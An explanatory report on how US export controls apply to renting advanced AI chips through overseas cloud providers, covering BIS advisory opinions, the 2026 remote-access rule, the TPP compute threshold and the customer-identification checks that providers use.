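# Cloud customer identification as an enforcement tool for AI chip export controls

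## Controlled chips, rented computing power and customer checks

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave a country or pass to particular foreign buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies these controls to the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models. A company that cannot buy those chips may still be able to rent them over the internet from a data center in another country. Lawyers and officials use the term "remote access" for using a controlled chip over a network without ever taking possession of it. A firm that rents out computing power is a compute provider, whether it is a giant cloud company or a small business that rents out only AI chips, and its customer is the tenant.

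Customer identification, also called know-your-customer or KYC, means collecting and verifying information about who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use a service for. Governments have long required banks to do this. Export control uses it more narrowly, to find out whether a customer renting access to a chip through the cloud is a company to which it would be illegal to ship that chip.

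### Why the United States restricts AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first controls aimed at AI chips in October 2022, with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Its stated concern was China's policy of military-civil fusion, which puts commercial technology to military use. BIS explained its reasoning more fully in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule it never enforced and has since rescinded. It concluded that foreign armed forces and intelligence services would use advanced AI to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It also expected them to use AI to track and surveil citizens. It also cited US intelligence warnings that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support offensive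 cyber operations.

The restrictions fall on chips because training an advanced model takes a very large number of them working together. Training involves feeding data through a model and adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Model designs and the code around them are often public or can be reverse engineered, as BIS acknowledged, but a large cluster of chips is bulky, expensive and hard to hide.

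The harm that BIS describes comes from using the chips, though, and a user doesn't have to own them. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia can download the weights as a file, and the model is no different from one it trains in Shenzhen.

### How the Export Administration Regulations work

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods with military uses. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists four categories that are "subject to the EAR": everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, foreign goods with enough US content, and certain foreign goods made directly from US technology or software. An AI chip designed by a US company and made in a Taiwanese factory can therefore stay under US rules after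 it reaches a third country.

An exporter first classifies the item. Chips above certain performance levels fall under entry 3A090 of the control list, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090, so putting a chip inside a server does not free it from control. BIS rewrote the chip entry in October 2023, in a rule again titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and divided it into paragraph .a for the most powerful chips and paragraph .b for a band below them. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Paragraph .a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800, and it falls under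 paragraph .a.

Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the item's classification, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

Destination is the simplest of these tests. The EAR sort countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* draws that list from State Department notices. The list includes China, Russia and North Korea. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately each time.

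Whether an export needs a licence can also depend on the end user. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that may not receive items under the EAR without a licence. Since November 2023 it has also required a licence for advanced chips going to any company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of a chain of corporate control) in D:5 or Macau, wherever the company operates. The regulation's example is a cloud provider with its headquarters in China and its servers in another country. Exporters were still asking in 2026 whether this requirement survived the collapse of the 2025 rule, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

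The third test is end use. The 2022 rule already had an end-use test for items intended for a supercomputer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) (the "remote-access rule") has been in force since 19 November 2026. It added another end-use test, for chips going to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau.

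A chip that requires an export licence can still be sold abroad if the licence is granted. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia would receive permission to sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). In January, BIS issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which it considers applications for chips of that class case by case.

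All of these tests apply to movements of an item, and the EAR define three:

- An export, under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, is in the main an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. Sending a server from California to Malaysia is an export. If the server only passes through Malaysia on its way to China, the law treats it as an export to China.
- A reexport, under *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, such as the same server going on from Malaysia to Thailand.
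- An in-country transfer, under *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, is a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country. The server's Malaysian owner might sell it to a neighbour down the road.

### What counts as knowledge

The real user and purpose of exported chips are harder to establish than the destination, which is on the shipping label. A seller may be mistaken about the user or purpose, or may prefer not to find out. The remote-access rule therefore applies when the party moving the chips has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, a word with a special meaning in the EAR.

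BIS defines knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. Investigators may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. The wording has been in the EAR since 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, and targets wilful blindness. US anti-bribery law has the same test, where it matters most when a company pays a bribe through an agent and later claims not to know what the agent did with the money. Renting chips through a middleman raises much the same problem.

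Under this definition, a provider that ignores obvious warning signs cannot use a lack of proof as a defense. But if a provider asks sensible questions and receives convincing false answers, it may not have knowledge, and then a rule that depends on knowledge does not apply to it, even if a restricted company is using the chips. How much a provider should ask is therefore a legal question as well as a practical one.

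### How rented computing power reaches its user

Several companies usually stand between the factory and the person who types the commands. Each deals mainly with its immediate neighbours.

| Company | Its part | What it normally knows about the next in line |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs the chip and sells it, often to server vendors | The vendor's order, and sometimes the customer for whom the vendor is building |
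| Server vendor | Builds chips into servers and racks | The buyer, the delivery address and the payment; after installation, mostly repairs and warranty claims |
| Data-center owner | Supplies the building, power and cooling | Who leases the space and how much electricity the machines draw |
| Compute provider | Owns or leases the servers and rents them out | The account holder, payments, network addresses, number of chips and hours of use |
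| Reseller | Buys capacity in bulk and sells it on | Its own customers, whose names it may keep from the provider |
| Tenant | Runs its work on the chips | Any client for whom it is acting |

One company may fill several of these roles. The largest cloud companies own data centers, rent out the servers in them and design some of their own chips. A small provider may lease both its building and its servers, and sell most of its capacity through resellers. Export law has traditionally placed its duties on the exporter, which is near the top of the table. Information about who uses the chips is at the bottom, and it reaches the exporter only if every company in between asks for it and passes it on.

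The type of rental also affects what a provider can learn. The smallest unit is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The provider runs the software that divides up the server, so it can measure how heavily each virtual machine is used. Customers can often open an account in a few minutes with a credit card. In a "bare metal" rental, the tenant gets the whole server and installs its own operating system. The provider can still measure electricity and network traffic and can switch the machine off, but it ordinarily has no software of its own running inside it.

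Training a large model requires a dedicated cluster of hundreds or thousands of servers, joined by a very fast network and reserved for one tenant for months or years. The parties negotiate a contract, and the provider's sales staff, engineers and lawyers all deal with the customer before any work begins. Cluster tenants are therefore the easiest customers to question in advance, though they are also among the hardest to observe afterwards if the servers are bare metal.

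Buying access to a finished model is different from renting computing power. The customer sends text or images to a model that someone else has trained and operates, and gets answers. The customer never controls a chip and cannot use one to train its own model from scratch. Because the model's operator handles every request, it can learn far more about what the customer is doing than a company that only rents out servers can.

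### The questions a provider has to answer

Banking is the usual model for customer identification. Before opening an account, a bank takes the customer's name, address and an identifying number, and checks them against documents or databases. If the customer is a company, the bank asks which people own or control it. It compares the names with sanctions lists, asks what the account is for, and watches for payments that do not fit the answer. Cloud providers can make similar checks before opening an account. Monitoring customers afterwards is harder for a provider of bare-metal servers, because it does not see the calculations its tenants run, whereas a bank handles every payment it monitors.

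For chip controls, enforcement needs answers to six questions:

- Who is the customer? The provider needs a legal name, a registration number and a person with authority to sign, all backed by evidence.
- Where is it based? A local office is not enough, since the EAR look to the company's headquarters and to those of its ultimate parent.
- Who owns it? The beneficial owner is the person who in the end owns or controls a company, whatever name is on its papers.
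- Is it, or anyone behind it, on the Entity List or another restricted-party list?
- Who really uses the chips? The account holder may be a reseller, a contractor or a front.
- How much do they use? The remote-access rule applies only above a set amount of computing power, so the provider has to add up chips across a customer's accounts and sites.

Before signing a contract, a provider can collect documents that establish much of what it needs to know about a customer's identity, location and ownership, and whether the customer is on a restricted-party list. What the customer uses the computing power for, and how much it uses, can change on any day after the contract starts, so these documents are not enough to check them.

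### An invented example: 1,000 chips in Malaysia

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 H100 chips for a year from a provider that runs a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia. It wants them as a dedicated cluster of bare-metal servers. The company writes on the order form that the capacity is for a client, but does not name the client. The company is eight months old. It has a valid registration, one local director and an account at a Singapore bank, and it offers to pay for the first quarter in advance.

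The chips themselves have a clean history. The Malaysian provider, which has no Chinese parent, bought its servers from a US vendor in 2024. Neither Malaysia nor Singapore is in any part of Country Group D, and the vendor needed no licence for the shipment. (For new shipments to either country the remote-access rule now requires one, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.)

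The provider first confirms in the Singapore registry that the company exists, but the registry does not show whether it does any business of its own. The company's address is in Singapore, but its shares belong to a holding company in another jurisdiction, and the papers do not show who owns the holding company. Neither the company's name nor the director's appears on the Entity List. The 1,000 chips, at about 15,800 TPP each, total about 15.8 million TPP.

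The unidentified client could be a Malaysian bank that wants to keep a project quiet, a European start-up using a broker to get a better price, or an AI developer in Beijing. Everything in the file is consistent with all three. The provider can ask for the client's name and refuse the order if it does not get one. If it instead accepts the order and tells its sales staff not to ask, an investigator might later call this wilful avoidance.

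If the client is the developer in Beijing, a US vendor would have needed a licence to ship it the same 1,000 chips, whether to Malaysia or anywhere else abroad. But this deal involves no shipment. The provider still owns the servers and keeps them in Johor, and the client logs in remotely.

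## Why renting a controlled chip was not an export

Until November 2026, the Johor rental was not an export because no chip moved. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the same hardware would have required a licence.

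BIS took this position in advisory opinions, which are letters explaining how the EAR apply to an inquirer's specific facts. It wrote the three relevant opinions between 2009 and 2014, years before its first controls on AI chips.

### The 2009 opinion

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received the first inquiry in October 2008, when companies had begun to sell computing capacity over the internet. The inquirer described customers who stored data or ran set programs on someone else's machines. The provider could not see what the customer was running. BIS answered five questions in its reply of 13 January 2009.

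The most important question was whether renting out computing capacity fell under the EAR at all. BIS concluded that it did not, because the regulations cover commodities, software and technology, and the provider ships or transmits none of these to the user. The computer itself remains subject to the EAR, and moving it to another country may still require a licence. BIS made exceptions for anything extra the provider hands over. Sending the customer controlled software to install is an export of that software, and unpublished manuals or technical instruction can count as controlled technology.

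The inquirer also asked who the exporter is when a foreign customer downloads the output of a calculation from the United States. BIS decided that it is not the provider, unless the provider is acting as the customer's agent, because the customer gets the main benefit of the download. The customer is not the exporter either, since the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. The output of an AI training run is the model, so under the 2009 reasoning, a provider whose customer trains a model and downloads the weights has exported neither the chips nor the model.

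Did the provider have to ask about the customer's nationality? BIS said no, because the service was outside the EAR.

A fourth answer concerned a rule that did restrict remote use. License Exception APP allowed exporters to ship certain computers without an individual licence on the condition, among others, that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, either in person or "computationally". BIS confirmed that such a condition still applies when a computer's owner uses it to provide a service outside the EAR. But BIS excused grid and cloud providers from the condition, because a customer's work could run on any machine in a large pool and nobody could tell which.

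In 2009, BIS could already control who logged in to a computer by attaching a condition to the computer's export. Its reason for leaving cloud computing uncontrolled also fits a modern training cluster badly, because a provider that reserves 1,000 chips for one tenant for a year knows which machines that tenant is using.

The remaining question was about services to weapons programmes, where BIS gave a much less permissive answer.

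### The opinions of 2011 and 2014

The second opinion, dated 11 January 2011, concerns a provider's own staff (DeButts 2014). Under the EAR, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Cloud companies employed foreign engineers to maintain servers holding customers' controlled data, so the companies might have needed a licence for each engineer. BIS concluded that they did not. According to Latham & Watkins, it reasoned that the provider was not the exporter of its customers' technology.

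The third inquiry was about a "cloud-based storefront," where customers use a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS applied its 2009 reasoning and found no export of software. The user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. BIS added that some technology might still be exported in the process.

The inquirer also asked about certain encryption software that required a licence if it went to government users in many countries. BIS said those governments could use it on a US server without a licence, since nothing was exported to them. It added that a seller could send the same software abroad to a private company, which would set up a storefront there, and foreign governments could then use it remotely without any reexport taking place. The Johor rental has the same structure, in that the hardware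 goes lawfully to its owner and a customer who could not have received it without a licence uses it remotely.

These letters gave limited legal support to a market in AI computing. Latham & Watkins point out that the letters depend on their specific facts, deal with the duties of providers rather than users, and were never meant as a complete set of rules for the cloud. BIS warned in 2009 that any departure from the facts it had been given could change its answer. When BIS next amended the EAR for the cloud, in June 2016, it addressed the storage of encrypted technology but not the rental of processing power.

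The chip controls that began in 2022 did not close the gap. The supercomputer test covered only machines in China. Under the headquarters test, a Chinese cloud provider needed a licence to equip a data center in Johor, Malaysia, but a Malaysian provider could equip one without a licence and then rent all of it to a Chinese tenant.

### Weapons programmes, military intelligence and US persons

There were always some limits on whom providers could serve. The 2009 question about weapons programmes concerned § 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts people's activities as well as their shipments. Under the version then in force, a "US person" needed a licence to perform any contract, service or employment that the person knew would directly assist missile work in or by a country in Group D:4, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. A US person is, roughly, a US citizen or permanent resident,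 a company organized under US law, or anyone in the United States.

The inquirer had described computing capacity as a service, and BIS accepted the description. As a service, the business fell outside the rules on exports but under § 744.6, which applies to services whether or not any controlled item is involved. A US cloud company that knows its customer is designing a missile for a government in Country Group D:4 needs a licence even if every server stays in Virginia.

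BIS later added controls on military-intelligence users, broadly the intelligence and reconnaissance arms of the armed forces of China and certain other countries. These controls apply to controlled items intended for such users and to support that US persons give them. The Treasury Department's economic sanctions cover services as well as goods, and BIS reminded the 2009 inquirer that serving some customers might require a Treasury licence.

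The EAR restrictions in this group depend on knowledge, in the sense described earlier, and on what the customer is doing or which military body it serves. They do not cover a Chinese company that wants to train a chatbot, however large its order.

### The May 2025 statement on model training

AI made that boundary harder to draw, because a model that a company trains for commercial use may also be useful to an army. In a policy statement of 13 May, which it presented as an update to its advisory opinions, BIS (2025) determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence and weapons uses in D:5 countries and Macau. It listed three activities that might require a licence:

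- exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced chips to anyone, including a foreign compute provider, when the sender knows that the provider will use them to train models for a company with its headquarters in D:5 or Macau;
- transferring chips that a compute provider already has, through a change of end use or end user, when the new user will train models for such a company;
- any support or service by a US person that may assist such training.

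The three items covered chip sellers, foreign data centers and individual Americans, but only if the party knew the model "will be used for a WMD or military-intelligence end use/user". This was much narrower than a ban on training models for Chinese companies. For the statement to apply, a provider had to know both that it was supplying training for a company from one of these countries and that the resulting model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Identifying the customer establishes where the company is from, but the model's intended use depends on plans that the customer can keep to itself and may not have made when it signs the contract.

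The statement also did not create new law. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, connected it to the existing prohibitions on US-person support and military-intelligence uses, and A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* noted that BIS's guidance documents of that month were "not official rules". But BIS warned that it might put foreign parties on the Entity List, even without a violation, for training models that "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses for companies from these countries. A listed data center could lose its supply of US chips, a heavy penalty whether or not a court would have found its contracts unlawful. In companion guidance, BIS also described warning signs that a provider should investigate.

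The second item in the list is the hardest to reconcile with the 2009 opinion, because if renting out a server sends nothing to the customer, it is unclear how a new customer can amount to a transfer. One answer is that BIS considered the service in 2009, and found it outside the EAR, but considered the chip in 2025. The chip is still subject to the EAR after it reaches Malaysia, and a change in its end use within the country can count as a transfer. Both positions hold on that reading, but a transfer needs a licence only if a rule requires one for that particular use or user. BIS named weapons and military intelligence, but did not say in the statement that every remote customer with a Chinese parent counts as the chip's end user. Saying so would have brought ordinary rentals under the headquarters test at once.

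### A tenant correctly identified and lawfully served

Suppose that in early 2026 the provider in Johor vets the deal thoroughly. It refuses to sign until the Singapore company names its client. It also obtains the client's registration papers from Beijing, traces the shareholders and asks what the chips are for. What the provider could lawfully do next would depend on the intended use.

| What the provider learns | Position before 19 November 2026 |
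|---|---|
| The client is a Beijing company training a commercial model | No export licence needed for the rental |
| The client is also on the Entity List | The list restricts items, and on the 2009 reasoning the rental sends none; the listing is still a reason to ask more about the purpose |
| The model is for Chinese military intelligence | A licence may be required for the change in the chips' use, and for any US person who helps |
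| The client is under US Treasury sanctions | Treasury rules may forbid the service, whatever the EAR allow |

In the first row, the provider has correctly identified the tenant, its headquarters and its owners, and may still sign the contract. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, calls such rentals "perfectly legal" and adds that this was true even of data centers inside the United States. BIS had even less legal basis to intervene there, because selling chips to a US company operating in the United States is not an export.

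Providers also had little reason to ask about a client's purpose. The answer might bring them under the military-intelligence rules, and they were safe without asking as long as they did not ignore obvious warning signs.

BIS had some ways to change this without new legislation. Tan argues that it could have attached conditions on cloud use to its chip export licences but historically chose not to. Shipments to Malaysia or Singapore usually needed no licence, though, so BIS would first have had to require one. It did impose such conditions on chips going to China itself. Its H200 policy, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, required the recipient to use "rigorous" customer checks to keep prohibited parties from gaining remote access. A company in Shanghai that imported H200s under this policy therefore had to screen its remote users, while the provider in Johor had no such duty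 under the EAR.

It is unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still accepts this account of the earlier law. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the agency made "significant but contestable assertions" in the remote-access rule about the legal status of earlier data centers that served companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. Yet the same rule calls the control "new" and a "logical extension" of the existing ones, which would be odd if providers had already been violating it.

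### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent from US cloud companies. The most direct attempt at an estimate, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range from about 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a unit used to add up different chips.) It starts from data by the research group Epoch AI, in which the main US cloud companies account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. It then allows for what US AI laboratories rent and considers how much of the rest Chinese companies could be using.

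The top of the range is more than 13 times the bottom, and the author's main conclusion is that the true figure is unknown. If cloud providers keep count, they do not publish the number or, as far as the author knows, give it to the US government. Even the low figure would equal 670 clusters the size of the one in Johor.

Estimates of China's total computing power help narrow this down. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and remote access to clouds. Its total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of that comes from domestic companies' computing power and from the cloud. ChinaTalk's companion piece by a second writer, *A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates how much computing power Chinese AI companies need and also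 reaches about 2.8 million. The two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished. However, the second writer admits to a good deal of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

If ChinaTalk's range is roughly right, the figure of 9 million rented H100-equivalents is impossible, because it is nearly twice the highest plausible figure for everything China uses. The lower bound for rented chips looks more realistic, at about a quarter of the 2.8 million total. The two ChinaTalk pieces agree on the total, but that does little to confirm how much of it is rented.

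Statistics on who owns chips don't count this renting. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent offshore from its totals for China, so those totals understate what the companies can use. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024. The lowest estimate for renting is over six times as large, although the two are not strictly comparable because the smuggling figure covers one year and the rental figures describe capacity in use.

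Totals also don't show how the chips are distributed among tenants. The rentals Tan describes range from about 2,300 chips to 15,000. About 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Large companies were among the tenants. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) named Alibaba and ByteDance. According to Tan, Chinese customers have contracts of five to seven years for much of the capacity in Southeast Asia. Tan found far less information about rentals inside the United States, and guesses that Chinese companies avoid US data centers because Washington can collect intelligence there more easily.

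### The review after Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using the same kind of chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Drawing on Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. A few days after the accusation, BIS's enforcement staff began a review.

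Investigators set out to compile two lists of countries. The first covered countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China, which is ordinary work for export enforcement. The second covered countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely. Stanciuc notes that the second list was unusual because remote use was legal at the time. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had shelved its own draft rules, including one to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling.

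It was also unclear what BIS could do with the second list. Its powers were developed to control the movement of goods, and Stanciuc reports doubt about whether they cover cloud contracts. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question. Senator Dave McCormick, one of its sponsors, has said that BIS has "no authority to require a license" for remote access, according to Latham & Watkins. Tan's view that BIS could act through conditions on chip exports is compatible with this, because BIS had power over the shipment that put the chips in the data center and over later changes in their use, even though it may not have had power over the rental.

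## The November 2026 licence requirement for data centers

The remote-access rule added § 744.24 to the EAR on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center, or to put chips already there to a new use, if it knows that the data center will supply a large amount of computing power to a company from China or another Country Group D:5 country. The rental contract itself still needs no licence, so BIS avoided the question of whether it could license a rental. But a provider can seldom serve a large new tenant without buying chips or reassigning some it already has, and BIS now controls both steps.

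In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticized the Commerce Department, BIS's parent, for acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect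 access* (2026).

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the government issued the 132-page rule without the usual prior notice and comment, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It is an "interim final" rule, so it took effect at once, and BIS may revise it after reading public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

### What triggers the requirement

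For short, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau is a D:5 company. Under § 744.24, a licence is necessary when four conditions hold together:

- Someone exports, reexports or transfers a covered item within a foreign country.
- That party has knowledge, in the EAR's sense, that the item is for use in a data center.
- The data center will give a D:5 company "direct or indirect access" to its computing power.
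- The access will exceed 12,000,000 TPP.

Morrison Foerster lists the covered items as the advanced chips in entry 3A090, the computers in entry 4A090, and related software and technology. High-bandwidth memory is not covered, although it is also in entry 3A090. Encryption products that contain chips of this class are covered, so a seller cannot avoid the licence requirement by classifying a server by its encryption features.

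The Bureau of Industry and Security describes this control as covering data centers "wherever located", so a vendor shipping servers to Norway needs a licence if it knows that the Norwegian buyer will rent them to a developer in Beijing. If the vendor does not know this and has not ignored warning signs, § 744.24 does not apply to its shipment.

The word "indirect" covers access through middlemen. In the Johor example, the Singapore company that signs the contract does not appear from its papers to be a D:5 company, but its unnamed client may be one. If the client is the developer in Beijing, it gets indirect access, and the Singapore company's place in the chain makes no legal difference. The middleman still matters in practice, because somebody has to know about the client.

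BIS also dropped the hardest condition from its May 2025 policy statement, knowledge that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under § 744.24, the tenant's intentions hardly matter, and a Beijing company training a shopping assistant needs the same licence as one training a model for the army. The control covers running finished models as well as training them. A provider therefore mainly needs to establish who the tenant is and how much computing power it uses, which are easier to document than what it plans to do with a model.

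### Chips that are already in a data center

BIS controlled later changes of use as well as new shipments, so the rule also covers chips that providers had already bought by November 2026. If a data center begins to supply a D:5 company above the threshold after the original export, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence.

The May 2025 statement did not make clear when taking on a new customer counted as a transfer of the chips. BIS has now named supplying a D:5 company as an end use that requires a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original sale. So the Johor provider, which bought its servers lawfully in 2024 and has never dealt with BIS, needs a US licence before it gives the Beijing client 1,000 H100s in December 2026.

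The licensing duty has thus moved down the supply chain to the provider, which can at least ask its tenants who they are. The US vendor that sold the servers in 2024 could not have known about a tenant who appeared two years later.

The licence requirement can also apply to foreign-made products that contain US chips. Under the EAR's usual *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product falls outside US control if its controlled US content is below a set share of its value, 25 percent for most destinations. Under § 744.24, reexporters and transferors may not use that rule when anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use. Morrison Foerster call this a "see-through" provision because the regulations still apply to a US chip after a factory in, say, Thailand builds it into a larger system.

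The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that BIS has considerably narrowed its 2009 advisory opinion, which put computing services outside the EAR, without fully overturning it. A provider that rents a few dozen chips to a Chinese university is still selling a service that the EAR do not control. In the same rule, BIS abolished the control-list entry for model weights that it had created in January 2025 and never enforced. BIS therefore has no general control that would stop a D:5 company from downloading a model it trained abroad.

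### The threshold in chips and training runs

The Bureau of Industry and Security defined total processing performance in its October 2023 chip rule:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Chip makers count that as two operations in their data sheets, which is why the formula has a 2 in it and why TPP equals the advertised speed times the bit length. If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest result. Nvidia sometimes advertises double the speed that BIS counts, because the advertised figure assumes that half the numbers are zeros and the chip can skip them.

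An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a tenant can have up to 757 of them without exceeding the threshold of 12,000,000. H100s usually come eight to a server, so this is about 95 servers.

Developers do most of their training with 16-bit numbers, at which an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so 758 chips could perform:

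758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful comparison because its developer published the details. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 758 chips could do 70 percent of that in 90 days and all of it in a little over four months. Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the same cluster four years.

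BIS set the threshold near the size of a cluster that could reproduce a strong late-2024 model in a few months. A developer would want a far larger cluster to train a leading model in 2026. Fine-tuning, small experiments and modest commercial services can run on clusters below the threshold.

Newer chips reach the line in smaller numbers. These figures use Nvidia's published speeds and the same assumptions of 90 days, 40 percent utilization and 16-bit training:

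| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Training operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| B300 | 60,000 | 201 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100, but the threshold permits the same amount of training on either chip because TPP rises in step with speed. That is sensible, and a limit on the number of chips would not work this way. The B300 is an exception. Nvidia gave it extra speed at 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful mainly for running models, and TPP is based on whichever format gives the highest value. A tenant of B300s therefore reaches the threshold with about a third less capacity for ordinary training.

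TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how fast a tenant can compute but not how much it computes in total. A company can stay below the threshold by using 757 H100s and, if it keeps them busy for a year, perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times what training DeepSeek-V3 took.

The large rentals reported in the press are all well above the threshold. The smallest that Tan describes, at about 2,300 chips, would be three times the threshold even if the chips were H100s. BIS has not put a figure on the total. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China could have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million. The 1 million figure is close to the bottom of the much wider range for Chinese rentals from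 US cloud companies, though the two estimates measure slightly different things. One million H100s would make more than 1,300 clusters of 758. How much of this capacity BIS can now license depends on how many tenants share it and how they divide their orders.

### Adding up chips across sites and providers

BIS counts a tenant's access across "linked data centers" because a provider could otherwise easily evade a limit on each building by spreading the tenant's chips over several. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centers are facilities that their operators have joined into a single system, with pooled resources, work spread across the sites and copies of the same data at each. A digital connection can be enough to link them.

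Suppose one provider gives the Beijing developer 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 on the Indonesian island of Batam. Each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP. If the two are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the provider needs a licence. If the provider runs them as separate businesses with separate networks, each may stay below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to work out whether BIS would treat the sites as one, and to consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 customers from the rest. It also identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as points on which the industry should comment to BIS.

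It is less clear whose use a provider should add together. BIS's explanation refers in one sentence to access for "an entity" and in another to supplying "companies". If two unrelated Chinese tenants each rent 500 H100s in the same building, each has 7.9 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. Neither tenant triggers the requirement under the first wording, but the data center does under the second. A cautious provider will add up the use of all its D:5 tenants until BIS clarifies this.

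Neither method counts the total a tenant rents from unrelated companies. The Beijing developer could rent 500 H100s from the provider in Johor and 500 from a competitor in Bangkok. The Johor provider, which knows only about its own 500, could ask the customer to declare what else it rents. But the customer has good reason to leave something out, and the provider could check the answer only if its competitors shared their customer lists. BIS would not find out through licensing either, since neither rental produces an application under § 744.24.

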